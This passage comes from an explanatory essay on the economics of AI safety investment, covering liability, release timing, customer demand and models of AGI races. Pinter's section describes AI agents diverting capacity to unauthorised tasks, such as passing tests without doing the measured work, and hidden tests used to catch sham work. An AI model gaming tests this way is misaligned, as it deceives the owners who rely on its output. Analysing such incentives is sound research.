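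The result also fails when the firm is one of very many. If a thousand small stalls, each with its own refrigerator, replaced the single seller, nearly the same fraction of them would fail each day, so the town's total supply and the price would hardly change. A stall's revenue would then equal the value its produce adds to the town. With the same cost function, the best failure rate is 8.7%, and profit-maximising stalls would choose it. This holds only if the stalls fail independently. If they all drew power from one faulty cable, they would fail together, as products built on a single AI model might.

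Most industries lie in between. The 2013 critique extends the result to several identical firms with independent risks and finds that they still invest too little. In the desert town, adding a second seller of the same size narrows the gap, with each seller accepting an 11.9% chance of failure when the best level is 9.6%. Customers lose less from each failure because they may still be able to buy the other seller's produce. How much this protects AI users depends on whether they could switch to another developer at a similar price, and whether that developer would still be operating.

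A more basic limit of Proposition 1, when applied to AI, is that it treats spending on safety and spending on capabilities alike. In the model, investment is anything that makes the good outcome more likely, whether quality control that prevents a malfunction or research that produces a better product. The proposition therefore implies that a profit-seeking AI developer will spend too little on useful capabilities for the same reason that it will spend too little on safeguards. It does not show which shortfall is larger. A developer that spent more on both might increase its deployment risk, if the added safeguards could not offset the extra danger from a stronger AI model.

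The bad outcome in the model is also only a shortfall in production, which does no damage to outsiders. Magill and colleagues argue that governments are better placed to deal with harms spread widely across the economy. Such harms widen the gap between the failure rate the seller chooses and the best one. If every failure in the desert town also caused $1,000 of illness among people who never shop there, the best failure rate would drop from 4.8% to 3.2%, but the seller would still choose 9.1%. For a developer whose worst failures would mostly hurt outsiders, the harm it doesn't pay for, discussed in the previous section, probably matters more than lost consumer surplus, though lost surplus may well matter more in an ordinary outage or a faulty update.

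### A common loss that no single investor can change

Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, applies a similar idea to companies that use AI. Firms in his model own computing capacity and give it to AI agents. Each agent splits its capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without doing the work the test is meant to measure. The agent maximises the sum of the firm's expected profit and a score on the unauthorised task. The owner gains nothing from the score and cannot directly control the split.

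Pinter calls the capacity that goes to the unauthorised task diversion. Total diversion X raises the probability q of a common loss, which destroys part of everyone's output:

q = 1 − e^(−ξX),

where ξ measures how dangerous diversion is. As an example of agents harming other firms, Pinter cites the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

Two forces determine how much capacity agents divert. When they divert more, firms produce less and need fewer workers, so wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable, which draws capacity back to it. Pinter calls this price discipline. By contrast, a higher chance of the common loss encourages further diversion, because it reduces the profit a firm can expect but not the score on the unauthorised task.

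If the second force is strong enough, expectations can be self-fulfilling. In one illustration, where a common loss would destroy 99% of output, the economy can settle where agents divert about 3% of capacity and the chance of disaster is roughly 14%, or where they divert about 87% and the chance is roughly 99%. Pinter uses these parameters to show that several equilibria are possible and does not present them as estimates.

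To get a rough idea of realistic values, he asked four language models for three assessments each of an imaginary population of 10,000 software firms over one year. Their central answers imply that agents divert between 1% and 7% of capacity, that the annual chance of a common loss is between 0.1% and 1.3%, and that only one equilibrium exists. Two of the more adverse scenarios raise that chance to about 68% and 83%. All these figures rest on AI systems' opinions about AI systems, and nobody has yet estimated the model from data on real firms.

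### Why investment is too high

Before the agents act, owners decide how much capacity to install. Each owner takes the wage and the probability of a common loss as given, since one firm is too small to affect either. As in the desert town, people can trade claims that depend on whether the disaster happens, but they cannot pay to make it less likely.

For a given level of output, the firms' shares in Pinter's model are worth the same whether the disaster has a 1% chance or a 20% chance, so share prices give owners little guidance about the risk. The model assumes logarithmic utility, under which a loss that halves output halves what each share pays but doubles what each dollar is worth to its owner, and the two effects cancel exactly.

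At the level of capacity that owners choose, the effect of a further unit on human welfare is

β(k⁰ − μ) + β(k − k⁰) + β · q′(X) · ln ρ · x.

Here β is the weight on the future, and μ is the extra dividend a single owner expects, as a share of output. When every firm expands, output grows by the proportion k⁰ if the risk stays fixed, and by k once the risk adjusts. The last term is the product of the extra diversion x, its effect on the probability of a loss, and the fall in utility from that loss, which leaves humans with a fraction ρ of their income.

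The first term exists because when all firms expand, they compete for the same workers. Wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and agents divert more than any single owner allowed for. The second term reflects the further diversion that follows when the common loss becomes more likely. The third is the increased chance of that loss. If the loss would eliminate half of all income, raising its probability by one percentage point is as bad as a certain cut of about 0.7% in consumption.

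All three terms are negative as long as agents divert some capacity and the feedback through risk is not too strong. A small, coordinated cut in capacity then makes people better off. In Pinter's illustration, the last unit of capacity costs 0.200 in units of utility but is worth only 0.141 to society, and the best level of capacity is 14% below the market level. If owners could prevent all diversion, the three terms would be zero.

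The thousand stalls solve the desert town's problem because their failures are independent and average out. Pinter's firms are just as small, but they all share one risk, so splitting the economy into more owners makes each owner less inclined to consider that risk. If one controller ran the agents of many firms, it would recognise that diversion endangers all its clients' income, but also that diversion lowers their wage bills, so total diversion could rise or fall.

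### When investment is too low

The conclusion can reverse when AI capacity serves more than one industry. Pinter adds a second sector that makes consumer devices, which are combined with software in a final product. If device makers install more capacity, they produce more devices and software becomes relatively scarce. The price of software then rises, and the agents in the software sector shift capacity back to useful work.

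In his numerical example, agents divert 61% of capacity in software and 0.25% in devices. An extra unit of software capacity increases total diversion by 0.63 units and lowers welfare. An extra unit of device capacity reduces total diversion by 0.02 units and raises welfare, so the market invests too little in devices. Most of that welfare gain comes from additional useful production, with the price effect accounting for about 94% of the gain, and only a small part comes from the reduction in risk.

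Pinter varies how strongly agents pursue the unauthorised task across 27 combinations of parameters. Expanding device capacity improves welfare in 25 of them but reduces total diversion in only 14. In the other 11 of those 25, the investment makes a common loss more likely, but the added production is worth the risk. The exception disappears if buyers can easily substitute devices for software, because scarcity then barely raises the price of software.

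These results complicate the case for taxing computing capacity, because in the example a small charge on software capacity improves welfare while the same charge on device capacity reduces it. A uniform charge still improves welfare in all 27 combinations, but the gain is small. A charge equal to a tenth of the average marginal cost of installation is worth about 0.05% of consumption. To set separate rates, a government would need to know how much agents divert in each industry, which Pinter says would require precise estimates from data.

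Owners in the one-sector model can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to earn credit for sham work. Without the common loss, they would buy slightly too much verification for a given amount of capacity, because when all firms verify more, useful production grows and wages rise, which reduces the return each owner expected. With the common loss, they may buy too much or too little, depending on how much verification reduces the shared risk. Shifting a small amount of spending from capacity to verification has a clearer effect. Useful output stays roughly the same at first, but agents divert less, which makes a common loss less likely and leaves people better off.

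## The case that private caution can match or exceed what society wants

In Pinter's model of a two-sector economy, device makers install too little AI capacity because part of the benefit goes to other people. A developer may hold back an AI model for the same reason, since it ignores what its customers lose while they wait.

Sceptics object that harm to third parties does not by itself show that developers take too much risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* relies on such harm when it warns that companies may do too little to reduce risk. But whether developers are too bold or too cautious also depends on how much of the benefit of deployment they capture.

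### When a single developer gets the timing right

The simplest case in the model by Choi and colleagues has one period and no testing. As before, λ is the chance that the system is unsafe, C is consumer surplus, D is total harm and L is the part of it that the developer pays. B is the developer's profit from a safe system. The developer releases the system if

(1 − λ)B > λL, which means λ < B/(B + L).

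Society as a whole gains from the release if

(1 − λ)(B + C) > λD, which means λ < (B + C)/(B + C + D).

These two limits are equal when D/L = (B + C)/B. Subtracting 1 from each side gives

(D − L)/L = C/B.

The developer's timing is right when external harm divided by liability equals consumer surplus divided by profit. If the first ratio is larger, the developer releases systems that society would rather keep off the market. If it is smaller, the developer withholds systems that society would want.

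Suppose profit is $10 billion, consumer surplus $30 billion and total harm $100 billion. Society should want the release if the chance of harm is below 40/140, or 28.6%. The highest chance of harm the developer would accept depends on its liability. The last two columns of the table add a second period of equal weight and a test that catches 80% of unsafe systems.

| Developer's liability | One period: releases if the risk is below | Two periods: releases at once if the risk is below | Two periods: tests first if the risk is between that and |
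|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 66.7% | 71.4% | 90.9% |
| $25 billion | 28.6% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| $50 billion | 16.7% | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| $100 billion | 9.1% | 11.1% | 33.3% |

The $25 billion row also gives the social optimum in every column. At that liability, society's expected gain from each option is exactly four times the developer's, so both rank immediate release, testing and permanent withdrawal in the same order. With two equal periods, neither would delay release for a test that catches fewer than half of unsafe systems.

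In this example, a developer that paid for all the harm would be far too cautious, because it would refuse any one-period risk above 9.1%. Guerreiro and colleagues found full liability optimal because customers in their model keep no surplus. If customers keep some, the best liability falls to D · B/(B + C), which is a quarter of the harm in this example.

Excessive caution has a cost. With a liability of $50 billion and a 25% chance of harm, the developer stays out of the market and society forgoes an expected $5 billion. But too little caution can cost more. With a liability of $5 billion and a 50% chance of harm, the developer releases the system and society loses an expected $30 billion.

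The sceptical argument is most convincing for harms that a developer could largely pay for. If a developer with $100 billion in assets risks a $200 billion accident, it can pay for at most half the harm, and others bear the remaining $100 billion. It would still release the product at the right time for society if customers gained one dollar for every dollar of its profit. For a $1 trillion disaster, customers would have to gain nine dollars for every dollar of profit. The same company could therefore be too slow to release a product that might expose it to contract claims and too quick to release one that might help someone start an epidemic.

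The condition also applies only to a single developer, as Choi and colleagues find that rivalry can cause premature release even when it holds.

### Safety spending is a different decision

The only drawback of Choi and colleagues' test is the delay, which means lost benefits for both the developer and its customers. Safety engineering is different because the developer pays for all of it while others receive part of the return.

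In the example, suppose the developer can spend money to make the system less likely to be unsafe. If its liability is $25 billion, reducing the probability of an unsafe system by one percentage point is worth $350 million to the developer, because it earns $10 billion from a safe system and loses $25 billion from an unsafe one. The same reduction is worth $1.4 billion to society, which gains $40 billion from a safe system and loses $100 billion from an unsafe one. So even a developer with perfect release timing would refuse to pay $500 million for a safeguard that achieves this reduction, although society should want it.

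No single level of liability corrects both the developer's spending and its decision to release. To correct the spending, liability would have to rise to $130 billion, which is more than the total harm. The developer would then release a system only if the risk was below 7.1%, although society would accept 28.6%.

Customers keep some of the benefit of an AI system, which leads its developer to release too slowly and spend too little on safeguards. The desert seller bought too little refrigeration for the same reason. A sceptic who uses this external benefit to defend developers' release decisions therefore needs another reason to think they would spend enough on safety.

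### Business customers who pay for safer models

One reason private caution might match or exceed what society wants is that customers who suffer from accidents will pay to avoid them. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies a developer that sells access to its language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use chatbots to answer customers. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking damages the agency's reputation, so the agency has a reason to want a safer chatbot.

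The developer first decides how much safety training to give its language model, then bargains with each business over the fee. The businesses can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. Accidents become rarer as the amount of training data n grows, and their avoidable cost per unit of output is b/n^β, for positive constants b and β. The developer pays nothing for accidents, but it can charge more for a safer language model.

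Competition gives each business an extra reason to invest in safety, because a business with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. Much of its gain is a loss to those rivals, so businesses invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

They can even invest more than would maximise profit and consumer surplus together, which Tsoy calls market welfare. This happens when

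γ²(m − 1) + γ > 2,

where m is the number of businesses and γ measures how similar their products are, from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. Two businesses never reach this point, but five do if γ is above about 0.59.

For five businesses with γ at 0.8 and β at 1, Tsoy's formulas imply that they will use about 90% more safety data than is best for the industry's profit, and about 9% more than is best for market welfare. Adding competitors does not always increase safety, because each business then sells less and has less reason to pay for its own training.

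The developer may invest too little, because bargaining gives it only part of the value its safety work creates for the businesses. Suppose it gets half of the gain from each deal, charges a flat subscription and produces data that transfers imperfectly to its customers' tasks (a value of 0.5 for Tsoy's transfer parameter). It then does about a quarter of the safety training that would be best for the industry. If the businesses are still adding their own training, they make up the shortfall and the final products are just as safe, but the businesses pay more than if the developer had done the work once for all of them.

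Moving existing liability from the businesses to the developer has no effect on safety either, because the developer recovers the cost through higher fees. Safety depends on someone in the supply chain paying for the accident.

Market welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, which Tsoy includes only in an extension. The five businesses in the example invest too little again, instead of 9% too much, if accidents cause consumers more than about 22 cents of uncompensated harm for every dollar of avoidable cost to the business. This assumes that enough training could prevent all the harm to consumers.

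Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and limits the analysis to smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training data. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that gives sound advice about refunds, but it has little reason to pay for a safeguard that stops someone else from using the same language model to plan a biological attack.

### Which customers demand safety

How much pressure customers put on a developer to be careful depends on who the customers are. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security, identifies four markets for AI: businesses, consumers, governments, and the developer's internal use. According to the paper, businesses and governments are likely to be more averse to risk than consumers, so a developer that earns most of its revenue from them should have more reason to invest in safety.

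Consumers often cannot tell how safe a product is, and part of the danger falls on other people. Someone who buys an image generator gains nothing from a filter that blocks fake intimate pictures of strangers, and some buyers would pay to have it removed. When a developer uses a system internally, for instance to improve its advertising, no outside customer is there to object. CNAS recommends that developers disclose certain severe risks to the government, especially those from internal use, and that governments favour safer products when they buy.

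The paper's ranking of customers is an informed judgement, based on desk research and dozens of confidential interviews with companies, investors, safety experts and officials. It does not measure what any customer pays for safety. Government buyers may also want something other than stronger safeguards. A military customer can want a reliable system and still resist a developer's limits on its use. A CNAS podcast from March 2026 discusses a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over who decides how the military uses AI.

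### Deploying less than without risk, and still too much

Businesses that fear cyber attacks may use much less AI than they would if there were no attacks. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* shows why they can still use more than is socially optimal.

A bank in the paper's numerical example chooses how widely to use AI and how much to spend on security. Without cyber risk, the first unit of AI would bring it a net gain of 4. Each further unit brings less, because reorganising work becomes harder, and the bank would stop at 4 units. (The units are an index and have no direct real-world meaning.)

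Attacks add two costs. Let z be the square root of the AI's capability multiplied by the severity of a breach. Once the bank has chosen its best level of security, each unit of AI brings an expected breach loss of z and requires z − 1 of security spending. The gain from the first unit falls to

4 − z − (z − 1) = 5 − 2z.

When capability is 2 and severity is 1.25, z is about 1.58, and the bank uses 1.84 units of AI instead of 4. An observer might conclude that fear of attacks has made the bank too cautious.

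But a breach also hurts the bank's customers, partners and others who depend on its systems. If these outsiders together lose as much as the bank does, each unit of AI costs them another z. A regulator who could limit the bank's AI use but not set its security spending would choose 5 − 3z, or 0.26 units. If the regulator could also set security spending, the best level of AI use would be about 0.53 units. Cyber risk leads the bank to cut its AI use by more than half, but it still uses several times as much as is best for society.

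The paper reaches this result without counting any external benefit. If each unit of AI also gave the bank's customers a surplus of 1.58, perhaps through faster loan decisions, this would offset the loss to outsiders, and the bank's own choice of 1.84 would also be best for society. If the surplus were larger, the bank would be too cautious. A sceptic who asks how large this benefit is therefore cannot find the answer in the paper's ranking of private and social choices.

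The paper also explains why some businesses may refuse a better AI system. It assumes that more capable systems get wider access to data and more authority to act, which makes a breach more damaging. In a high-risk sector such as healthcare, the best level of use falls from 1.50 to 1.00 as capability rises from 0.5 to 2, then recovers to 1.68 at a capability of 5. The healthcare and financial firms in the example keep a system with a capability of 0.5 when offered one with a capability of 2. This reluctance disappears if companies can limit a system's access without losing its benefits.

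These examples use IBM's data on breach costs to set the relative severity of attacks across industries. The other values, including the losses to outsiders, are illustrative. The firms use AI rather than develop it, so the examples don't show how cautious a developer would be. They do show that firms cutting their AI use because of risk is poor evidence that their remaining use is safe enough.

### Developers would die in a catastrophe too

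Another reason to expect caution is that an AI disaster could also harm the people who run AI companies. The online commenter MatthewJBar makes this point in reply to a claim that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, could survive an AI disaster in a bunker. If AI caused human extinction, he writes, Altman "would die along with everyone else". On this view, developers have reason to avoid causing extinction even without the threat of lawsuits, so it doesn't matter that a company can't pay damages beyond its assets.

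The argument works for a person who has nothing else at stake. Suppose that everyone values their own life at 100 and the benefits of a safe AI system at 5. A selfish person with no shares in the developer would accept the system if

(1 − λ) · 5 > λ · 100,

which means a risk of death below 4.8%. Everyone else faces the same gain and the same loss, so this is also the right limit for all of them together. Selfishness does no damage here, because each person bears an equal share of the harm and receives an equal share of the benefit.

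A founder of the company also receives wealth and status if the system succeeds. If these are worth another 20 to her, she accepts the risk as long as

(1 − λ) · 25 > λ · 100,

which means any risk below 20%. At 15%, she goes ahead even though she might die. For each of the other eight billion people, the release brings an expected gain of 4.25 and an expected loss of 15. The founder bears her own share of the loss in full, but it is one share in eight billion, whereas her private reward goes entirely to her.

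Caring about her family does not change this much if they also gain enough from her wealth. If she gave the lives of ten relatives the same weight as her own, and counted their benefits too, her limit would fall to about 6.4%, much closer to 4.8%. That assumes she gains no more from success than before and her relatives gain nothing from her wealth. If success were worth 275 to the eleven of them together, the limit would return to 20%.

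*Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* describes a similar problem with noise pollution. Everyone might prefer a quieter market, but one customer's purchase hardly affects the total noise, so each buys the cheaper product and noisy businesses thrive, even though the customers suffer from the noise too. An AI company's staff and investors can face the same choice. An engineer who believes the work is dangerous may expect a colleague to replace her if she resigns, so she would lose her salary without reducing the danger.

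Neighbours can sometimes settle such conflicts directly. In the essay's example, a noisy bakery could compensate the few residents it disturbs, perhaps with free bread. But eight billion people have no practical way to bargain with an AI developer, and future generations, who would lose their chance to exist, cannot bargain.

Shared danger rules out the extreme claim that developers would knowingly accept almost any risk of extinction for profit. The founder in the example would refuse a risk of 25%. But the argument does not apply to harms that don't affect the developer's leaders, such as fraud against pensioners or an attack on a distant country's power grid.

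It also depends on what those leaders believe. A founder who thinks the risk is 1% when it is 30% will release the system and endanger herself along with everyone else. The optimistic developer in the example based on Guerreiro and colleagues' model likewise releases despite full liability. Better evidence about the danger could change the founder's decision if she accepted it.

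## The case that rivalry, more than the profit motive, raises the risk

The founder in the previous section's example refused a 25% risk of extinction because she would die too. Her refusal protects her only if nobody else takes the same risk. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous system, she faces the 25% risk anyway, and by holding back she only gives up the wealth and status that success would have brought.

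In several recent economic models of AI, a lone profit-seeking developer might be careful enough, because a catastrophe would also destroy the company and its future profits. Competition weakens that motive, because a developer that slows down loses customers to its rivals and remains exposed to their mistakes.

### Speed, safety and the number of firms

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources, such as computing power, between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down.

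When more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more of those resources on speed, and AGI becomes more likely to end in catastrophe. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they expect to lose from AGI rather than gain, yet they keep racing. Dziuda explains in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

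A simplified race with invented numbers shows how such a cutoff can arise. Suppose that N labs divide a fixed pool of resources equally. The first to reach AGI wins a prize P of $1 trillion if its system is safe. If the system is unsafe, every lab loses D, also $1 trillion. Let the chance of catastrophe, q, equal the share of its resources that the winner spent on speed. Before anyone knows who will win, the arrival of AGI is worth

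(1 − q) · P/N − q · D

to each lab. Each lab chooses the split that serves it best, given what the others do. The table assumes that labs discount the future by 10% a year, and that the whole pool, spent only on speed, would produce AGI in two years on average.

| Labs | Chance of catastrophe | Value to each lab when AGI arrives | Chance of catastrophe with four times the resources |
|---|---|---|---|
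| 1 | 17% | +$652 billion | 12% |
| 2 | 23% | +$156 billion | 21% |
| 3 | 25% | $0 | 25% |
| 5 | 27% | −$121 billion | 28% |

In this example the critical number is 2 + P/D, or three labs. With five labs, AGI costs each lab $121 billion on average. But a lab that wins can expect to gain $465 billion, while a lab beaten by a rival can expect to lose $267 billion, so none drops out. If all five cut their spending on speed to 10%, AGI would be worth $80 billion to each. No lab will do this alone, because it would give the others a better chance of winning.

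The last column shows another result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they reduce the danger when there are fewer firms than the critical number and increase it when there are more. In the example, two labs expect to benefit from AGI, so they want it soon. Extra resources shorten the wait, which lets them shift some effort to safety. With five labs, each expects AGI to hurt it and so has some reason to delay it. That reason weakens when every lab has more resources, because AGI then comes soon whatever any one lab does.

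A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the danger in a crowded race but increase it in a race between two labs. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain so they can invest in safety.

The finding that more firms mean more danger does not hold in every model. In an earlier model by Polborn (2025), one of the same three economists, all players in a contest choose the same level of dangerous activity, and only the most reckless player determines which levels can last. The danger in that model comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes everyone less reckless.

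### Releasing early to keep customers

Developers can also race after they have finished their systems. In the two-firm version of Choi and colleagues' model, each developer can release its system at once or test it for a period first. If one developer releases first and its system is safe, it keeps a share k of the market, more than half, when the other joins later.

The paper gives several reasons for this advantage. Users' prompts and corrections help a developer improve its system, which attracts more users. A developer with a better model can use it internally to build the next one faster. Customers who have adapted an AI agent to their habits lose that work if they switch. Hagiu and Wright, whom Choi and colleagues cite, argue that the advantage may be smaller where rivals can get similar data or where more data soon stops helping.

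Suppose the market yields $10 billion of profit and $30 billion of consumer surplus per period, and an unsafe system causes $200 billion of harm, of which the developer pays $50 billion. These figures meet the condition under which a single developer's timing is right for society. Each system has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and the test catches every unsafe system. If two developers release together, each gets half the profit and causes half the harm.

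A lone developer that releases without testing loses an expected $2 billion in the first period (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2). Society's expected loss is $8 billion. The developer would therefore test first, as society would want.

A rival changes this, because an early release now also wins customers for the second period. If both periods count equally, that advantage is worth

(k − ½) × (probability that both systems are safe) × $10 billion.

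Rivalry matters only when both systems are safe, because a developer has the market to itself if its rival's system is unsafe. If the two systems share some weaknesses, so that their risks have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both are safe is 72%.

If the first mover keeps 90% of the market, the advantage is worth $2.88 billion. This exceeds the $2 billion cost, so each developer releases early whatever the other does. Both end up $1 billion worse off than if both had tested, and society is $8 billion worse off.

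If the first mover keeps 70%, the advantage is worth only $1.44 billion, and neither developer would release early if it expected the other to wait. But a developer that expects its rival to release early will do the same. The two then split the first-period market, which halves the cost of an early release to $1 billion. There are two stable outcomes, one where both wait and one where both release early, and which one occurs depends on what each developer expects of the other. Choi and colleagues call the early-release outcome a race driven by fear of missing out.

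Similar technology makes races more likely. If the first mover keeps 80% of the market, its advantage is worth $1.92 billion when the two systems' risks are independent and $2.40 billion when the systems are either both safe or both unsafe. Only the second figure exceeds the $2 billion cost, so shared weaknesses can be enough to start a race.

Rivalry can also make developers too cautious. Suppose now that the chance of an unsafe system is 25%, that testing reveals nothing, and that the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe. A lone developer would release its system to find out whether it is safe. It would expect to lose $5 billion in the first period but earn $7.5 billion in the second, when it could withdraw an unsafe system and keep selling a safe one.

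With two developers, whichever releases first bears the whole $5 billion loss. If it keeps 60% of the market, it earns only $4.5 billion afterwards, because the other developer waits for the result and then takes the other 40%. So neither releases, and society forgoes an expected $10 billion.

Choi and colleagues find that, as the chance of an unsafe system rises, the typical problem changes from premature release to too little release. When the chance is high enough, developers stay out of the market in the first period whether they compete or coordinate.

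### When both sides share the loss

A developer in that model loses nothing when its rival's system fails. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies a catastrophe that ruins both sides. Two players, which could be countries or companies, decide when to deploy AGI worth V. Deployment costs I, and the system is safe with probability π. The player that deploys first, the leader, receives

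(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

while the other, the follower, receives

SπV − (1 − π)D.

S is the follower's share of the prize, which Tan expects to be close to zero, and D is what each player loses in a catastrophe. The expected loss (1 − π)D is the same in both expressions, so it drops out when a player compares them. A player prefers to lead when

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π),

and no loss, however large, changes this threshold. Deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only when

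V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π).

Suppose that deployment costs $100 billion, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, a catastrophe costs each player $1 trillion, and the follower gets none of AGI's value. A player prefers leading to following if AGI is worth more than $125 billion, but leading has a positive expected value only above $375 billion. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region", where players deploy at an expected loss. If AGI is worth $300 billion, the leader's expected loss is $60 billion and the follower's is $200 billion. If a catastrophe instead costs each player $2 trillion, the upper limit rises to $625 billion and the lower limit stays the same.

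One of Tan's two proposed remedies is private liability, which falls only on the player that deploys and so does not cancel out. Tan finds that a liability of 2D eliminates the suicide region. In the example where D is $1 trillion, whoever deploys an unsafe system would have to pay $2 trillion on top of its own loss. Players would then hold back until AGI is worth $625 billion, the value at which deployment starts to benefit the two of them together.

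The other remedy is prize-sharing, for instance through a windfall clause, a promise by the winner to give away part of any extraordinary profits. Tan's thresholds imply that the suicide region closes when the follower's share reaches

S = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D),

which is 40% in the example. Both players then wait until AGI is worth $625 billion, as they do under the liability rule.

Prize-sharing seems more practical than liability when the risk is a global catastrophe. Tan argues that liability deters unsafe deployment even if nobody could enforce it after an existential disaster. But the judgment-proof problem weakens that deterrent, because a developer can't pay damages that exceed its assets. A winner that must share its prize pays when things have gone well and it has the money. The two sides would still need to trust the promise to share, which is hard if AGI would give the winner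 the power to break it.

The loss cancels only because Tan assumes that the other player will deploy if the first does not. If neither deploys, neither loses anything. In the $300 billion case, a player that could rely on its rival to wait would face an expected loss of $60 billion from deploying and none from waiting, so it would wait too.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, develops this objection. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by racing whatever the other does. The essay assumes that the winner of a safe race gains W, that an uncontrolled AI costs each side D, and that nothing happens if both hold back. Racing alone then pays only if (1 − q)W exceeds qD, where q is the chance that the winner loses control. If

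q > W / (W + D),

each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. For someone who thinks a catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, the limit is 10%. Above it the race becomes a stag hunt, a game in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and both sides prefer restraint.

Everywhere in Tan's suicide region, a player that deploys alone does worse than if nobody deploys, so mutual restraint is also stable there. Abraham, Kavner and Moon make a similar argument. Tan replies that it applies before a race begins, whereas his model describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. The disagreement is therefore about whether rivals can verify each other's restraint. The prospect of a larger catastrophe does not deter a player that is sure its rival will deploy, but it strengthens an agreement that both sides can check.

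### How much of the danger rivalry explains

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the contest for first place from the harm that labs do to one another. In his model, labs pass through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on research into stronger models. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

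Delay gives safety research more time. Gan measures the benefit as the reduction in cumulative hazard, roughly the accumulated danger of a catastrophe, from one more month of delay. In a race of N labs, a lab accepts the month only if this benefit is at least

N · r + κ(N − 1)g.

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's chance of winning, and g is the share of the labs' total value that goes to the winner as a prize. The first term contains N because each lab counts only one Nth of the danger it creates. The second term is the reward for beating the others. For three labs, with r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and g at one half, the sum is about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule that maximised their joint value, the labs would accept a delay with a benefit of only 0.25%.

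| | Computing power for research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, no reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs, common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In Gan's calculations, the share of the improvement that comes from ending rivalry depends on which problem is fixed first. With three labs, removing the reward for arriving first would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is about 91% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. If each lab first had to count all the danger from its own research, the chance would fall to 33% even with the contest in place, and ending rivalry would then account for only about 39% of the total improvement.

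The two answers differ because the causes multiply each other. When a lab counts only a third of the danger it creates, every reason to hurry, including the prize, weighs three times as much relative to that danger. There is therefore no single percentage split of the danger between rivalry and the harm that labs leave to others.

Gan also disagrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about restraint by a single firm. According to UChicago Harris, if one company convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can be better off. In Gan's model, how rivals respond to a small amount of restraint depends on the size of the prize. With three labs, rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times what each lab keeps without it, and speed up if it is less. One lab's restraint then achieves much less than a common rule.

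### Wanting to be first for other reasons

A developer can take part in these races without caring about money. The prize could be scientific fame, national power or influence over how AI develops. A developer that valued such a prize at $1 trillion would behave like the profit-seeking labs in the invented race.

Concern for the public can even speed up a race. Tan considers a player that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, and so expects to spare the world some harm by leading. Tan calls this expected benefit the "saviour premium". It equals the loss from an unsafe system multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities of safety. In the example with a $1 trillion loss, if a developer thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance, the premium is $100 billion. That covers the entire cost of deployment, so the developer would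 deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing to it.

The premium grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the developers that worry most have the most reason to hurry. Two developers can each believe they are the safer one, though at most one is right. Tan sees this reasoning in the public statements of Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who founded xAI. A developer that counted the public's losses as its own would have a larger D, and so a stronger reason to race against any developer it considered careless.

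In the example based on Choi and colleagues, two developers competing for customers would test their systems before release if both wanted the greatest total benefit for society. They would do so even if the first mover kept 90% of the market, because moving customers from one developer to the other adds nothing to that total. But a developer that wants to serve the public only by leading the industry still gains from moving first.

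None of these results requires the winner to take everything, and less extreme rewards make the race less dangerous but do not end it. Choi and colleagues' result requires only that the first mover keep more than half of the market, although larger shares make early release more likely. In the example, Tan's suicide region persists until the follower gets 40% of the prize. In Gan's model, halving the value of a head start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. In the invented race between five labs, halving the prize lowers it from 27% to 18%.

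Gan also finds that labs would stop racing if they published every finding immediately. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would speed up all of them, so each would take into account the full danger to all of them. They would slow down to the pace a common rule would set. In practice, labs publish with delays and keep some work secret. Publishing would also help foreign competitors, whom the model leaves out.

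### Prizes and dangers that the models assume

Critics reply that these models assume the size of the prize and the size of the danger, the two quantities that matter most. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume, among other things, that firms see enormous value in being first and that AGI might cause an existential catastrophe. Tan assumes that whoever comes second gets almost nothing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people may overestimate the gains from winning such a race, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If several developers can reach a similar level within months of one another and customers switch easily, the prize for coming first may be modest.

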